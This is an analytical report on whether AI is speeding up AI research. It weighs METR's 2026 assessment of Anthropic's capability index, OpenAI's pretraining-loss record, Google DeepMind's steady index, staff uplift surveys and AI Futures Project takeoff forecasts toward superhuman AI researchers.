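Here *s* describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best match all the known scores at once. Suppose, for example, that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and *s* is 0.1 for both:

| Model's capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
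|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% |

An improvement from 130 to 140 shows up more on the easy benchmark and one from 150 to 160 shows up more on the hard one, but both are ten-point gains on the index. The index can place two models on the same scale if enough benchmarks overlap, even when no single test is useful for both.

The slope of the index is the number of points models gain per year. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Companies train them with a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

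The size of a point is arbitrary, so a slope of 14 points a year means little by itself. The ratio of two slopes means more because it doesn't depend on that size. But the ratio measures acceleration fairly only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. The formula assumes a spacing between points that nobody can check directly. If newer benchmarks stretched the top of the scale, steady progress would look like acceleration.

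The scores are also noisy. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a 90% confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans about 7 points, as much as the best models gain in half a year, so a slope based on a few months of data can be badly wrong.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's own version of the index, AECI, also covers its unreleased models. In 2026 the company invited METR to examine this and other internal data. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

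METR's team worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. It interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included training compute, measurements of each stage of training, benchmark scores for internal models, and Anthropic's own forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and the company could refuse requests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic for its analysis.

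METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI slope, main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI slope, other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Slope with models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

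A slope 1.9 times as steep means that Anthropic's models made as much progress in one year as they would have made in almost two at the earlier pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay reads the recent trend in METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier trend about 15 points a year.

At those rates, small errors matter. If a lucky set of tests inflated the newest model's score by three points, the year's true gain would be 26 points, and the acceleration calculated from only the first and last models would fall from 1.9x to 1.7x. METR's fit uses every model, so one inaccurate score would change its estimate less.

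The 1.1x to 2.9x range is a more serious concern than the confidence interval, which is calculated on the assumption that the method of analysis is right. At 1.1x, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain, so the AECI data make a substantial acceleration likely but don't prove it. METR's judgment of about 2x also relies on evidence that it could not publish.

METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make its earlier progress look too slow and its acceleration too large. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case competitors' scores could be inflated and 1.4x could understate Anthropic's real acceleration.

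Unreleased models make a one-time jump less plausible. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with Claude Mythos being a big step up and the pace otherwise staying the same. In a system card, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of about 1.7x using only the earlier data. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9x. Those models kept improving quickly after Mythos, which a single jump can't explain.

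However, a jump combined with a smaller acceleration also fits the same data well. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for Anthropic's researchers to benefit from the new model raised this to 1.69. These fits are informal, and dprkay made them with Claude's help, but they show that part of a year's gain may come from one unusually good model.

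### How much of it did AI cause?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was already growing in the earlier period, so the old trend includes the progress from that growth. Compute could explain a steeper trend only if its growth had sped up.

Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that other factors, such as faster hiring or faster growth in experiment compute, could also have helped speed up progress. He also raises the possibility that progress became easier, so the same research effort produced more. A new training method could cause this by opening up many easy improvements at once.

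METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted them. For the pace in October 2026, METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this guess and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, according to dprkay. One considered it the biggest factor, and the other considered it one of the two biggest. Another researcher favored a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

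METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own. AI could still contribute a lot by speeding up the people who lead the work, but this finding rules out the simplest argument for the 80%, which would be to point to particular breakthroughs that AI made. METR gave little weight to the informal staff polls that produced the 12x figure because people had answered without much thought.

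The public can't check the rest of the argument. METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

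Mowshowitz infers from this that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true for the acceleration itself, but it is less clear for AI's share of it. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them. The 80% is best treated as the opinion of careful people who saw far more evidence than outsiders have. Their conclusion also doesn't seem to simply reflect their expectations, since Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

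### From twice as fast to 1.7x

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project got their figure of 1.7x by combining METR's two judgments, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration.

There are two simple ways to take 80% of a doubling. The extra progress is 100% of the old pace, and 80% of that gives a pace of 1.8x. But causes of faster research usually multiply, since a better-staffed company also gets more out of its AI tools. Dividing the doubling into factors that multiply gives

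AI's contribution = 2^0.8 = 1.74x,

and the remaining causes contribute 2^0.2, or 1.15x. The two factors multiply to 2x. The AI Futures Project's 1.7x matches this version, and the difference between the methods is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the inputs:

| Total acceleration | AI causes 50% | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.14x | 1.23x | 1.3x |
| 1.4x | 1.18x | 1.31x | 1.4x |
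| 2x | 1.41x | 1.74x | 2x |
| 3x | 1.73x | 2.41x | 3x |

METR would not be surprised by any total in the table, and all three shares are compatible with its judgment that AI probably causes most of the acceleration. The acceleration due to AI could therefore be anywhere from just over 1.1x to 3x.

The two inputs also describe different periods. The AECI slope is an average over the year from October 2025, while the 80% refers to the end of that year. If AI's help grew during the year, the average would understate the latest pace. In one version of their analysis, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI's contribution was only 1.2x in May 2026. dprkay suspects that the total acceleration was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently. A year of noisy scores can't distinguish a steady 1.9x from a pace that rose from 1.5x to more than 2x.

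The 1.7x figure describes the overall pace of progress, not the AI R&D progress multiplier. If two thirds of progress comes from algorithms, as Greenblatt assumes, algorithmic progress must be about 2.05 times as fast to raise the overall pace to 1.7x. If the share is half, as in *AI 2027*, it must be 2.4 times as fast. The implied speedup of researchers' labor is larger. These figures compare today's pace with the historical one, so they understate the multiplier if ideas have become harder to find.

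### Anthropic's "twice as fast" threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, includes a safety threshold defined as a doubling of the overall pace of progress with AI automation as a plausible cause. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing or expecting such a doubling, but one caused by faster growth in compute or other inputs doesn't count.

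This kind of threshold can detect a danger that Anthropic's earlier argument left out. In its review of the February 2026 risk report, METR had objected that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. A company's research could progress twice as fast while its models still couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job.

A threshold for pace is hard to apply, though, as Anthropic's next risk report showed. In the public version, from August, the company said AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of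 1.97x from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful when the uncertainty ranges from about 1.3 to 3. But to someone who reads only the public version, "not yet" suggests a comfortable margin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

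Anthropic's public estimates varied over the following months. Mowshowitz notes that in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, the company estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. By early November, Anthropic thought it might soon meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already had.

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on how much of the doubling AI must cause. METR's judgment of about 2x and 80% is enough if AI only has to be a plausible main cause, but 1.7x falls short if AI alone must double the pace. A company that wants to know when it has crossed such a threshold should decide in advance how much AI must contribute. It should also choose the earlier period for comparison in advance, because the size of the acceleration depends on that choice.

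### Google DeepMind's steady index

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

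The laboratory also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Like Anthropic's automation ratings, this figure describes who does the work, not how fast it gets done. The steady index is much better evidence about the pace, though the laboratory has published less about its method than METR has.

Only weeks later, however, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster launch schedule, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

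These statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a lot of the research and only making up for that difficulty. The index would then show no acceleration, even though progress would slow down without AI. A company can also launch more often without progressing faster, by releasing smaller improvements. And something may have changed between October and late November. But the October report described a measurement and the interview included no new one, so the interview is weak evidence that Google's pace has increased.

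If Anthropic's pace has doubled and Google's has not, AI assistance may help Anthropic more, perhaps because Anthropic has better coding agents or uses them for more of its research. Alternatively, something other than AI may have sped up Anthropic. The two indices also may not be comparable, since each company chooses its own benchmarks.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement. Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that companies should track loss and use it to set shared safety standards.

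The version OpenAI reports is log-perplexity, the average over all tokens of

−log(*probability the model gave to the token that actually came next*).

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these models typically gave the right token probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47%, and a model that always gave it a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Loss has no ceiling like a benchmark's maximum score of 100%, and a company can apply the same test for years.

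*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's record of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This was surprising because standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, suggest that improvements should shrink as loss falls.

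A sevenfold change in this slope does not mean OpenAI's research is going seven times faster. Equal drops in loss, like equal gains in index points, don't always take the same research effort, and the fitted slopes average over very uneven progress. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, as much as the early trend line falls in more than three and a half years. With steps this large, progress can easily appear to accelerate when a new generation of models arrives.

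In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw offers an explanation for the break in the trend that doesn't involve AI speeding up research. OpenAI had struggled for about two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The trend breaks at almost exactly the time of Spud. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and quickly used compute it couldn't exploit before. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for another large training run.

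gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, only that other explanations should have to beat it, which seems fair. It explains the timing of the break, and it predicts that the decline will slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Pachocki's own remarks fit it too. He wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, which suggests that he did not think AI had already caused one.

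According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note, two capability indices, the ECI and METR's own, don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures prediction without any written reasoning, whereas benchmark scores also depend on how much a model gains from reasoning at length. If a model had a much better loss but gained less from reasoning, its benchmark scores could therefore stay close to the old trend. METR gives such notes less review than its full reports.

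Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. If AI assistance mostly helped Anthropic improve that stage, the loss curve would show none of that improvement. Conversely, looking only at loss would greatly overstate OpenAI's acceleration if the improvement in pretraining added little to what its finished models can do.

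### Late reasoning models and the choice of baseline

The blogger nostalgebraist has made the best argument that METR is measuring something other than AI assistance. The industry's top ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models. In a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist argues that this was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025, when they sped up by a similar factor and Anthropic took the lead.

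On this view, each company accelerated once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic did so later. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. If the industry had accelerated once because of reasoning models and again because of AI assistance, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not.

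Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, which is consistent with nostalgebraist's explanation because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. Google's steady index and the lack of a break in OpenAI's benchmark scores also fit the explanation well. So does METR's lower estimate of 1.4x for all developers, though if catching up were the only cause of Anthropic's faster pace, that estimate should be closer to 1x unless Anthropic had also moved ahead of the old trend. METR believes other causes contributed in late 2025, which is compatible with nostalgebraist's account of how the acceleration began. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why it has continued, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

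The measured acceleration also depends heavily on the baseline. METR's earlier period begins in March 2024, and Epoch AI dates the industry's acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, so for the industry, METR's baseline is almost entirely a period of fast progress. An analyst who used 2022 and 2023 as the baseline would find a much larger acceleration, but would wrongly attribute the speedup that came with reasoning models to AI assistance. For Anthropic, if nostalgebraist is right, METR's baseline is a period of slow progress, which makes the later acceleration look unusual.

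### Tests that companies train for

Companies know which abilities benchmarks measure and train their models on similar tasks. If Anthropic put more effort into such training after October 2025, its AECI score would rise faster even if its models' other abilities improved no faster than before. METR acknowledges that this could have inflated its estimate.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI suggests that the concern is realistic. Three of the four measures it examined accelerated when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there may not have sped up because companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions.

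Even without deliberate targeting, an index can only include tasks that someone can score. METR therefore limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. This matters especially for AI research, because much of what people still contribute is deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean. If models are improving at twice the old rate on problems with clear answers but at the old rate on research judgment, an estimate of 2x overstates how much progress has sped up in the abilities that limit further automation.

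Public competitions that record how quickly people can train a small model to a fixed level of performance measure algorithmic progress directly, without capability indices. METR examined several of these records in an August 2026 note, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* Two of them, for a small language model called nanoGPT and for the image dataset CIFAR-10, include contributions made with language models. None of the records showed a clear acceleration, although METR found clear changes in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. METR found the lack of a clear acceleration somewhat puzzling, because researchers had reported that even simple AI systems could beat the best known solutions to several optimization problems.

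Participants in these competitions have fewer resources than Anthropic and use public models, and after years of work on the same small problem there may be few improvements left to find. The records are therefore weak evidence against an acceleration inside a leading company, but they show that good AI tools don't speed up algorithmic progress everywhere.

More data from Anthropic may settle part of the dispute. If late adoption of reasoning models caused the acceleration, AECI should keep rising in a straight line at its new slope. If AI assistance is the cause, the slope should keep getting steeper as the models improve, unless limited compute or harder-to-find ideas slow progress. dprkay points out a weakness in this test: people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, which may push the index toward a straight line however fast the models are improving.

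## Putting the estimates into a takeoff model

Today's measurements can show, at best, how much AI speeds up research now. To get dates from a takeoff model, the modeler also has to assume how quickly that speedup will grow.

### From multipliers to dates

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland divided the takeoff into steps between four milestones and gave each milestone an AI R&D progress multiplier. Their milestone dates assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute does not grow after that.

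| Milestone | Multiplier | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human researchers | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence, much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

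A constant multiplier of 25 would shorten the 19-year step to nine months, and a constant multiplier of 250 would shorten it to less than one month. The simulation raises the multiplier from 25 to 250 during the step, and the median dates for its start and end are four months apart.

The 19-year estimate is more uncertain than the multiplier. Its 80% interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years, so even with the multiplier fixed at 25, the step could take anywhere from five weeks to 15 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

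The multiplier for the present is easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original one for the start of the scenario, so by this measure progress was most of a year behind the scenario.

Other measures, such as revenue and computing power, were closer to the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, raised this to between 70% and 90% in August 2026. The group converts such a figure into a date by dividing the scenario's timeline by it. The scenario takes about 1.75 years to get from April 2025 to automated coding, so at 75% of that pace, the same progress takes 2.33 years and ends in mid-2027. But the overall pace averages AI's effect on research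 with measures like revenue, which can stay on schedule even if research does not speed up at all.

### Entering the right quantity

A modeler who has only a staff survey needs to convert the reported labor speedup into a speedup in algorithmic progress before using it as the multiplier. Suppose staff report a labor speedup of 12x, and the next step would take unaided humans four years. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 12x labor speedup makes algorithmic progress only 3.9 times as fast, so the step takes about a year. Using 12 as the multiplier would give four months.

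The opposite mistake is to enter a progress multiplier into a model that takes coding uplift as an input. The AI Futures Project's current model is one example. It calculates the effect of limited compute itself, so entering a progress multiplier would count the bottlenecks twice and make the forecast too slow.

Counting overall progress as algorithmic progress causes a different error. Suppose models used to gain 15 points a year on a capability index, 10 from better algorithms and 5 from more training compute. If AI assistance raises the total to 29 while compute still contributes 5, algorithms now contribute 24 points instead of 10. The multiplier is therefore 2.4, although the overall pace has not quite doubled.

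If training compute stopped growing, models would gain 24 points a year. A modeler who treated all progress as algorithmic would predict 29. One who correctly started from 10 points but used the change in overall pace as the multiplier would predict 19.

Even the 24 may be too high, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson gives an invented example in which a method multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in small runs and by 4 in runs 100,000 times larger. Progress from such methods would slow if training runs stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, because he guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time. He wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

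### Extrapolating coding uplift

The AI Futures Project used to forecast automated coding from METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete. Nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough for automated coding, or whether any would be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, and gave the most weight to uplift.

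The target is the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The simple version of the method assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only the part of the speed that AI adds, which is zero when AI has no effect. The time until AC is then

doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

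Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x at AC. The added speed (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, AC would arrive in May 2028.

The results for other inputs, in months from August 2026, are:

| Coding uplift now | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
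|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 31 | 44 | 71 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| 2x | 4.2 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 4x | 2.7 | 9 | 13 | 21 |

Kokotajlo considers 1.04x, from METR's second trial, something like a lower bound on the present uplift. For errors of the same proportion, the time it takes AI's added speed to double matters much more than the present uplift. Halving the present added speed delays AC by one doubling, or 5 months, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 21 months. Lowering the present uplift from 2x to 1.2x delays AC by a year, and shortening the doubling time from 5 months to 3.5 brings it forward by six months, but the first change cuts the added speed by 80%, while the second cuts the doubling time by 30%.

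The uplift at AC matters less. The AI Futures Project's full model puts it at 32x instead of 20x, which would add less than four months. A reader of the August update raised a more basic objection, that even a large speedup for human coders doesn't show that AI can work without them. By definition, a company has reached AC when it would rather lose its engineers than give up AI. With an uplift of 20x, it would keep a twentieth of its coding output without AI, so AI alone would have to produce more than that. This is a low bar unless some essential step still needs a person, in which case AI alone might produce nothing usable. The full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, and no measurement of uplift can test that.

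In the full model, growth also speeds up as AC approaches, which is one reason Kokotajlo's final median was November 2027 rather than May 2028. Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo found it striking that the methods based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave him nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, but the team acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced its guesses, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

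### Does survey bias cancel out?

The estimate of the doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's staff polls. In September 2025, heavy users of Claude Code reported a median speedup of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5. About seven months later, Anthropic published the 4x figure for Mythos Preview. The added speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months.

The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend in Anthropic's capability index, so it counted the gain as about a year of progress instead of seven months. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that growth was slower.

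The team accepts that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this does not affect the growth rate unless the bias has increased significantly. That is correct if staff always overstate the added speed by the same factor. For example, if the true speedups were 1.125x and 2.5x, the added speed would be half of what staff reported each time, but it would still have grown twelvefold. AC would arrive one doubling later because AI would be starting from a lower level.

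Other constant biases do not cancel. If staff overstated the whole speed factor by 20%, the true speedups were 1.04x and 3.33x, and the added speed grew 56-fold, so the polls understate its growth. The developers in METR's first trial overstated their speed factor by about 1.5. Dividing 1.25x by 1.5 gives a slowdown of about 0.83x, which makes the added speed negative, and the method can't extrapolate from a negative number.

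A growing bias is more worrying, and it could arise even if nobody exaggerates. If people report how much faster AI makes them at their current tasks, their answers will increasingly overstate the gain in the value of their work as AI lets them add tasks they would never have done by hand. The hypothetical researcher who built dashboards had a 4x speedup on current tasks but only a 1.75x gain in value.

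Suppose the same thing happened at Anthropic, so that value uplift rose from 1.25x to 1.75x while the uplift reported in polls rose from 1.25x to 4x. The added value would have grown threefold instead of twelvefold. With the same adjustment for Mythos Preview, it would have doubled every 8 months, and AC would be about three years away instead of 21 months. This case is not extreme, since Greenblatt's guess for research engineering that spring was also 1.75x.

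Differences between the polls could distort the growth rate in either direction. The 1.25x is a median among heavy users, while the 4x is a geometric mean among 130 people. If heavy users gain more than others, polling them again might have produced a figure above 4x and a shorter doubling time. But Anthropic's broader questionnaire of August 2025 found an average gain of 1.5x. If we start from that figure, the added speed grew only sixfold, and the adjusted doubling time is about 5 months.

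The polls in between don't show smooth growth either. The median was 2x for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The reported gain therefore quadrupled within a few months, stopped growing, and then tripled.

Other evidence gives a wide range of growth rates. In METR's survey of technical workers, the reported value uplift rose from 1.3x for March 2025 (recalled a year later) to 2x for March 2026, which implies a doubling time of about 7 months. Respondents predicted 2.5x for March 2027, which would be a sharp slowdown in growth.

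METR's trial on a fixed research task, which did not rely on self-reports, found a 1.8x speedup from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, a model about four months newer. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast on that task, the extra speed from AI doubled in about three months. This supports the faster estimates, but only for one task.

The 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in October 2026 also fits fast growth. Starting from 4x in March, a doubling time of 3.5 months would give 13x by October, and one of 5 months would give 9x. But this only confirms that people's answers kept rising. If the bias in those answers was growing too, another poll of the same kind would not reveal it.

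### The November 2026 update

Less than three months after the August update, METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues concluded from it that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of the three authors' versions of the August model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November.

Kokotajlo's August inputs, an uplift of 2x with a doubling time of 5 months, imply an uplift of about 2.5x in November for coding alone. That is well below the 3.7x speedup of all research labor that a 1.7x overall pace requires with Greenblatt's constants. If METR's estimate is right, the team probably erred more on the level of uplift than on its growth rate. The team had used Anthropic's polls to estimate growth but had heavily discounted the level of uplift reported in them.

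The team then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in several ways. SAR now means roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The 2025 definition required AI to match the best researcher at 30 times the speed.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
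| Recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation ratings | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software-only explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |

To get the February date, the team ran the August model with its original input ranges and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7x figure for November. Also requiring AI's contribution to have been 1.2x in May gave a later date, because AI's contribution had typically grown even faster in the simulations that matched only the November figure.

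Filtering treats the 1.7x as certain, but METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3x or 3x. A forecaster who trusted the August model would give some weight to the low prior probability it assigned to AI contributing at least 1.7x. If METR's evidence is five times as likely when AI's contribution is at least 1.7x as when it is lower, a 4% prior rises to 17%. It reaches about 50% only if the evidence is 25 times as likely.

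Someone who distrusts the August model has less reason to keep the 4%, but also less reason to trust the simulations that passed the filter. Those simulations come from the far end of the model's range, where it is least tested. The May condition uses more of the evidence, so its later date is probably the better guide.

The other methods are less independent than they look in a table of six. Several rely on the same year of data from Anthropic, and two use the same staff polls. Two of the trends, automation ratings and research taste, are at least about something other than coding speed. Epoch AI warns in its list of AI research tasks that forecasters risk extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. All the simple trends run this risk, because research includes work that none of them tracks.

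Taking everything together, all the authors now expect SAR in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks before 2028. Before METR's assessment, Kokotajlo gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The team's forecasts had already moved a lot. Its December 2025 model put automated coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the newer model assumed smaller speedups before full automation. Then, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

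Lifland and colleagues considered wrong inputs and flaws in the model's structure as explanations for the November miss, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Halstead had mentioned some possible causes in August. The model's data on compute and other inputs dated from December 2025, and he had since come to expect more spending on chips. The data also did not fully account for a rumored backlog of pretraining improvements that might produce unusually fast progress in 2026. Early results from an unpublished test suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers, but the team was not using research taste to forecast AC.

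If the pretraining backlog caused the extra speed, a modeler who attributed that speed to AI would extrapolate a temporary boost and let it compound.

### Replies to the forecast

The most detailed criticism comes from Karthik Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article explaining its assessment. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) reconsiders a calculation from that article, in which a serial labor acceleration of 7x was enough to explain a speedup of about 1.6x. He now finds 7x implausible. Under Greenblatt's formula, if output grows with the square root of staff numbers, a 7x acceleration would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experiment compute than its frontier models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

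OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's compute or headcount they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. According to Tadepalli, the median answer was 30% of compute or 40% of headcount. He calculates that this implies a labor acceleration of only about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%.

The comparison with 7x is unfair, though, because the 1.3x is relative to GPT-5.2, already a capable model, rather than to working without AI. If GPT-5.2 made researchers twice as productive, the total uplift would be 2.6x. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3x. His method is still a good check on the polls, since people who report 12x should be willing to give up almost all their colleagues. He also suspects that asking for a multiple encourages high answers, and that people who say "12x" would hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive.

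His objection about experiment compute matters more for the forecast. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Greenblatt's formula implies that if experiment compute were twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no help from AI. Labor would then need to be only about 2.1 times as fast, instead of 3.7, to reach 1.7x overall. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that allowing for growth in experiment compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

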